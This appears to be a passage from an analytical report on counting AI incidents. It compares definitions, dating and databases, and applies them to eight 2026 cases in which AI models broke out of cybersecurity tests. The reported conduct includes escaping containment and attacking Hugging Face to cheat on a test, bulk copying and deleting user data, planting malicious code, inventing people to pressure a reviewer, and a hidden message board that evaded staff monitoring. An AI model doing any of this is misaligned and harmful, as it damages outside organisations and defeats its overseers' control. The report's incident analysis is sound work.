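The old definition is easy to apply, because the researcher only has to remove 50 near misses from Year 2. To apply the new one, the researcher has to search the submissions that editors rejected in Year 1 for the 40 near misses. Here both definitions give a rise of about 30%, so most of the published 80% rise came from the change in definition. If the two results had differed, it would have meant that near misses and actual harm were growing at different rates.

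Recoding is sometimes impossible because nobody kept the rejected submissions. When Romer couldn't improve her poorer data, she degraded the better data to match. An AI researcher could do the same by keeping only the 2026 incidents that an editor would have found in 2021, from the newspapers and languages the database followed then. That would remove most of the Kosovo cases, for example. The resulting count would be too low, but comparable with the older one.

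Trends are easy to misread when a report adds a category. The FBI's 2025 internet crime report was the first to have a section on AI, which included about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The 2024 report had no such section, so a chart showing zero for that year would be wrong.

Varying the severity threshold shows which incidents account for the trend. In the example, incidents with an injury or death fell slightly, so the whole increase came from less serious ones. Minor harm may really have increased, but journalists may also have started covering cases they used to ignore. Journalists are less likely to have missed deaths, which makes severe events a better guide to whether the danger has changed.

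But severe events are usually few. If the risk of death were the same in both years, at least 8 of the 13 deaths would still fall in Year 2 about 29% of the time. A researcher could combine several years or wait for more data, but shouldn't describe this as a 60% rise in deadly AI.

It also helps to count the people harmed, not just the incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID incidents of wrongful arrest after face-recognition errors in 2022 and six in 2024, but the number of people involved rose from six to somewhere between 15 and 71.

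### When the total matters more than the rate

A rate is the right measure for judging whether a product is becoming safer or is safer than what it replaces. The number of crashes involving driverless cars will rise as the cars become more common, even if they crash less often than human drivers and the roads become safer overall. Their crashes are best compared with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

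The total matters more than the rate to anyone who has to deal with the consequences. If harmful chatbot conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, crisis lines and hospitals may have had more people to help, even though each conversation was less likely to go wrong. A regulator that looked only at the rate might conclude that the problem was going away without intervention.

The total also matters more when a single event would be catastrophic. Suppose each use of an AI system has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a disaster, and people use it a billion times a year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 10%. If developers halve the risk per use while usage grows tenfold, the chance rises to about 39%.

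## One group of 2026 incidents under different rules

The effect of a definition is easier to see in a few related cases than in thousands of records. In 2026, AI models from four developers attacked real organisations over the internet during tests of their hacking skills. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to learn how much damage it could do. The model usually has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, and it isn't supposed to touch anything outside the exercise.

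### Eight cases

The first case to become public involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, the company disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

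Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day. The models should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. In each case, a model had entered a different organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed.

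In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Models from Meta and Google had also reached real systems during Irregular's tests.

In the eighth case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who refused.

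In this table, the plausible worst harm is a judgement. It supposes only that whatever stopped the attack had failed.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Harm that occurred | Plausible worst harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | Control of an outside system, changes to its settings, access to personal information | Loss of the system and its data | Not public |
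| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | April–July, exact date not public | 24 July | 30 July | Bulk copying of a company's user data, deletion of records | Loss of the company's live database | Not public; the model didn't stop itself |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | April–July, exact date not public | 24 July | 30 July | Malicious software on 15 systems, theft and use of a security company's login details | Malicious software on many more systems | A public software library removed the package after about an hour |
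| Anthropic, research model | April–July, exact date not public | 24 July | 30 July | Break-in at one company | Deeper access to that company's systems | The model stopped itself |
| Google, Gemini | May | Not public | 18 September | Access to three companies' systems, reportedly without taking information | Theft of the companies' data | Not public |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not public | Not public | August | Break-in at an outside service | Too little is public | Not public |
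| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | About 11 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Access to internal data and login details at Hugging Face, breaches at four other platforms | Theft of customers' data, or tampering with AI models that others download | Hugging Face detected and contained it |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | None found | Malicious code in a public software project | A human reviewer, then AISI's security team |

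(The details of the January case come from SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), and the four other platforms from the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).)

Most of these facts come from the organisations that built the models or ran the tests. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four cases, with access to staff and transcripts. AISI also plans a review by METR. Google's account became public only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story, and it leaves the most important gaps in the table.

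### Replaying a near miss

Anthropic's July report credited its research model with stopping after identifying its target as real. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, for which researchers reran the model from several points in the same attack. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

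This changes the entry under "what stopped it" and also suggests a way to measure near misses. The US nuclear regulator has to estimate how often a working generator would have failed, but an AI developer can rerun the model from just before it stopped. If the model continued the attack in 14 of 20 reruns, for example, an analyst could put the chance of further damage at roughly 70%.

A replay is less informative if the model can identify it as a replay. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. However, the newer models acted only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate against a real target could be much lower.

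None of the eight cases clearly counts as a near-catastrophe. The AISI case may come closest, because code in a public project can reach everyone who installs it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances, and it credits human vigilance more than any technical barrier. The potential harm depends on how many people use the project and how soon someone else would have spotted the code.

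### Four definitions applied to the same cases

Whether each case qualifies depends on the rule:

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database (AIID) | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Incident | Harm | Open | Probably not |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Incident | Harm | Open | Probably not |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Incident | Harm | Probably not | Probably not, but arguable |
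| Anthropic, research model | Incident | Harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Google | Open | Harm or near harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Meta | Probably an incident | Harm or near harm | Too little is public | Too little is public |
| OpenAI | Incident | Harm | Probably not | Open |
| AISI | Hazard | Near harm | No | Probably not |

The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Stolen login details and deleted records fit easily under harm to property, while AISI's case is a hazard unless the harm turns out to be greater than AISI found. Google's case is harder to classify. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model didn't retrieve any information, and the definition doesn't settle whether entering someone's system without taking or breaking anything is a harm.

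The AIID excludes failures that stay inside testing, but these incidents aren't excluded because the models reached real systems. AISI's case qualifies as near harm because the reviewer who refused the code had no connection to the test. The research model's case would have been borderline if the model had scanned its roughly 9,000 targets but stopped before breaking into any, because an editor could then have treated the stop as a safeguard that worked.

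Two cases might qualify under the EU's definition because they involved personal information or user data, and the fundamental rights it covers include data protection. But the affected people may not live in the EU, and it is unclear whether bulk copying of one company's user data is large enough in scale under the Commission's draft guidance.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, so if the code covered them, the deadline was 29 July, a day before the public announcement. It is not publicly known whether the company told the Commission privately.

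California's SB 53 is the narrowest of the four. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the incidents could only qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developer to defeat the developer's controls. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because these tests measured hacking skill and gave the models no reason to deceive their developers. The developers may still have nothing to report, because most of the cases don't involve that kind of deception.

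In the AISI case, the model deceived strangers rather than Anthropic. Anthropic's October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calls this "a severe form of dishonesty", but the law's clause on deception covers only deception against the developer. A model that lies to the public to plant malicious code could therefore fall outside that clause.

Two cases are less certain. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence, but found weak signs that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation didn't match its internal state. One type of monitor would also have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning would have convinced the monitor that nothing was real. A lawyer could argue that this is deception, although a model that has misled itself isn't obviously deceiving anyone else.

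The other is OpenAI's. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), the Japanese version of its Hugging Face record, includes a *Washington Post* article about OpenAI models that set up a hidden message board to swap ways of cheating on a security test, which staff didn't notice for weeks. If that was part of the same episode, the episode looks much more like an attempt to avoid the developer's monitoring. OpenAI would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

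### From one episode to at least twenty runs

The number of incidents depends on what the compiler counts:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Test run in which a model took unsanctioned action | At least 20 |
| Organisation or platform that a model broke into | At least 13 |
| Case, as the table above divides them | 8 |
| Developer | 4 |
| Shared fault in the test arrangements | 3 |
| Whole episode | 1 |

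The first figure consists of seven runs at Anthropic, ten at AISI and at least one each at OpenAI, Google and Meta. Assigning each case to every developer involved gives five to Anthropic, two to OpenAI, and one each to Google and Meta. This adds up to nine cases instead of eight because it counts AISI's case twice.

Grouping the eight cases by shared cause gives three incidents if the cause is how the tests were set up. Six cases, four from Anthropic and one each from Google and Meta, came from Irregular's misconfigured tests. In the other two, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, and AISI left the internet open on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own cases and AISI's. This grouping is useful because one fix, closing the internet connection in Irregular's tests, would probably have prevented the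 first six cases.

But Anthropic's view of the cause changed within six weeks. In July, it described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had misread strong evidence in ways that let them continue. On this view, Mythos 5's behaviour at Anthropic and at AISI should be grouped together, although one test was open by mistake and the other by design.

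Anthropic also reran parts of Mythos 5's attack on its own tests with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which supports the view that its behaviour was part of the cause. A compiler could reasonably record both the open connection and the model's recklessness as causes, since neither would have done the damage alone. In October, AISI published its own follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*.

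The group is also one of the few for which anyone has published a measure of exposure, in this case the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's July search, 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's total includes every run that might have had internet access, and most of those probably gave the model no route to a real target, so the gap doesn't mean that AISI's tests were thousands of times as dangerous.

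### How the databases counted

The AI Incident Database (AIID) follows the eight-way division. Its *AI agent system developers* page lists Anthropic's cases under four numbers (1627, 1628, 1629 and 1685) and has one number each for OpenAI (1604), AISI (1633), Meta (1649) and Google (1700).

Anthropic's first three cases have three incident numbers, one for each affected organisation, whereas three companies share Google's single number. The difference is reasonable because Anthropic described three models in three different exercises, while Google's case has so far appeared as one evaluation. Even so, a developer that publishes more detail ends up with more recorded incidents. Each of Anthropic's three records lists the same 16 reports and Google's lists one, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how serious a case was.

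It is also uncertain which incidents belong in the group. The same page includes an OpenAI agent that went outside its test during an evaluation and compromised a chip-design server, but the server was the company's own (1803). Other records cover a Claude model that posted details of a security weakness on public websites (1613), and agents under evaluation that accessed records at Indian organisations (1774) or tried to exploit a research organisation's website (1828). A compiler who included all four would have twelve cases instead of eight.

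The OECD's monitor both splits and merges. It recorded OpenAI's case on 21 July and again on 28 July. Anthropic's first three cases appear together on 30 July, in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and again on 1 September, in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Two records from August combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta:

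| Date of the record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Yes | | |
| 28 July | Yes | | |
| 30 July | | Yes | |
| 10 August | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 23 August | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 September | | Yes | |

These six records cover five cases. The total is nearly right only because the duplicate records happen to offset those that merge separate cases. A count by developer would show four incidents at OpenAI, although there was only one.

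The automated summaries also disagree about the facts. The record of 10 August, the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), attributes all three companies' cases to Irregular's misconfigured tests, which conflicts with other accounts of how OpenAI's models got out. The first record treats the Hugging Face breach as a disruption, while that of 23 August calls it harm to property and "the AI ecosystem", although the OECD's definition doesn't include the latter among its kinds of harm.

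### Event dates and disclosure dates

The eight cases also fall in different months depending on the date used:

| | January–June | July | August | September | Date not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By event | At least 3 | At least 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| By disclosure | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The incidents in this group had begun by January, but dating them by disclosure makes them look like a sudden outbreak in the summer. Much of the clustering arose because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start its search. Without that search, Anthropic's four cases might never have reached any database.

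The choice between disclosure dates and event dates also affects how many episodes the merging rule produces. Under Jalil's rule that a panic ends after a month without new reports, the disclosures form a single episode from July to September. The events form at least two, because nothing in the group is known to have happened in February or March. If none of the undated cases fell in June, the events form three.

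Dating incidents by disclosure could also mislead a researcher studying whether regulation worked. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. At least seven of the eight events happened before then, but four of the disclosures came afterwards. A researcher using disclosure dates would find no improvement, even if enforcement had stopped the problem completely.

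The AI Incident Database (AIID) dated Anthropic's first three cases to 30 July, the day they were disclosed. According to the same editor's note in the database's *Incident 1627* (2026), *Incident 1628* (2026) and *Incident 1629* (2026), Anthropic hadn't given the date of the event and had said only that the earliest cases went back to April. Using the disclosure date follows the database's order of preference. Readers can easily find this fallback in the notes but can't easily filter for it.

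The January case is more surprising because Anthropic published the month, yet the database displays the case under September, eight months too late. A date field that accepted "January 2026" without a day would avoid this error. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page has a smaller discrepancy. It dates AISI's case to 26 July, but AISI gives 25 July as the first day.

The AIID's description of the harm in the Opus 4.7 case is also out of date. It repeats the July report, which mentioned access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's September report adds that the model copied user data in bulk and deleted records. The database has attached that report to the incident, but a researcher who relied on the summary would underestimate the harm.

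### How regulators have responded

Alabama has opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

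The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a model could do far more damage during a test without it counting as a serious incident under the Act. That would be odd, because developers often switch off safeguards for these tests, which makes the models more dangerous than the versions they sell.

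The reported plans don't mention Google, although its model entered three companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini thought the sites were part of its test. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July but withdrew it after studying the transcripts more closely. Google's explanation may be correct, but it needs the same kind of check.
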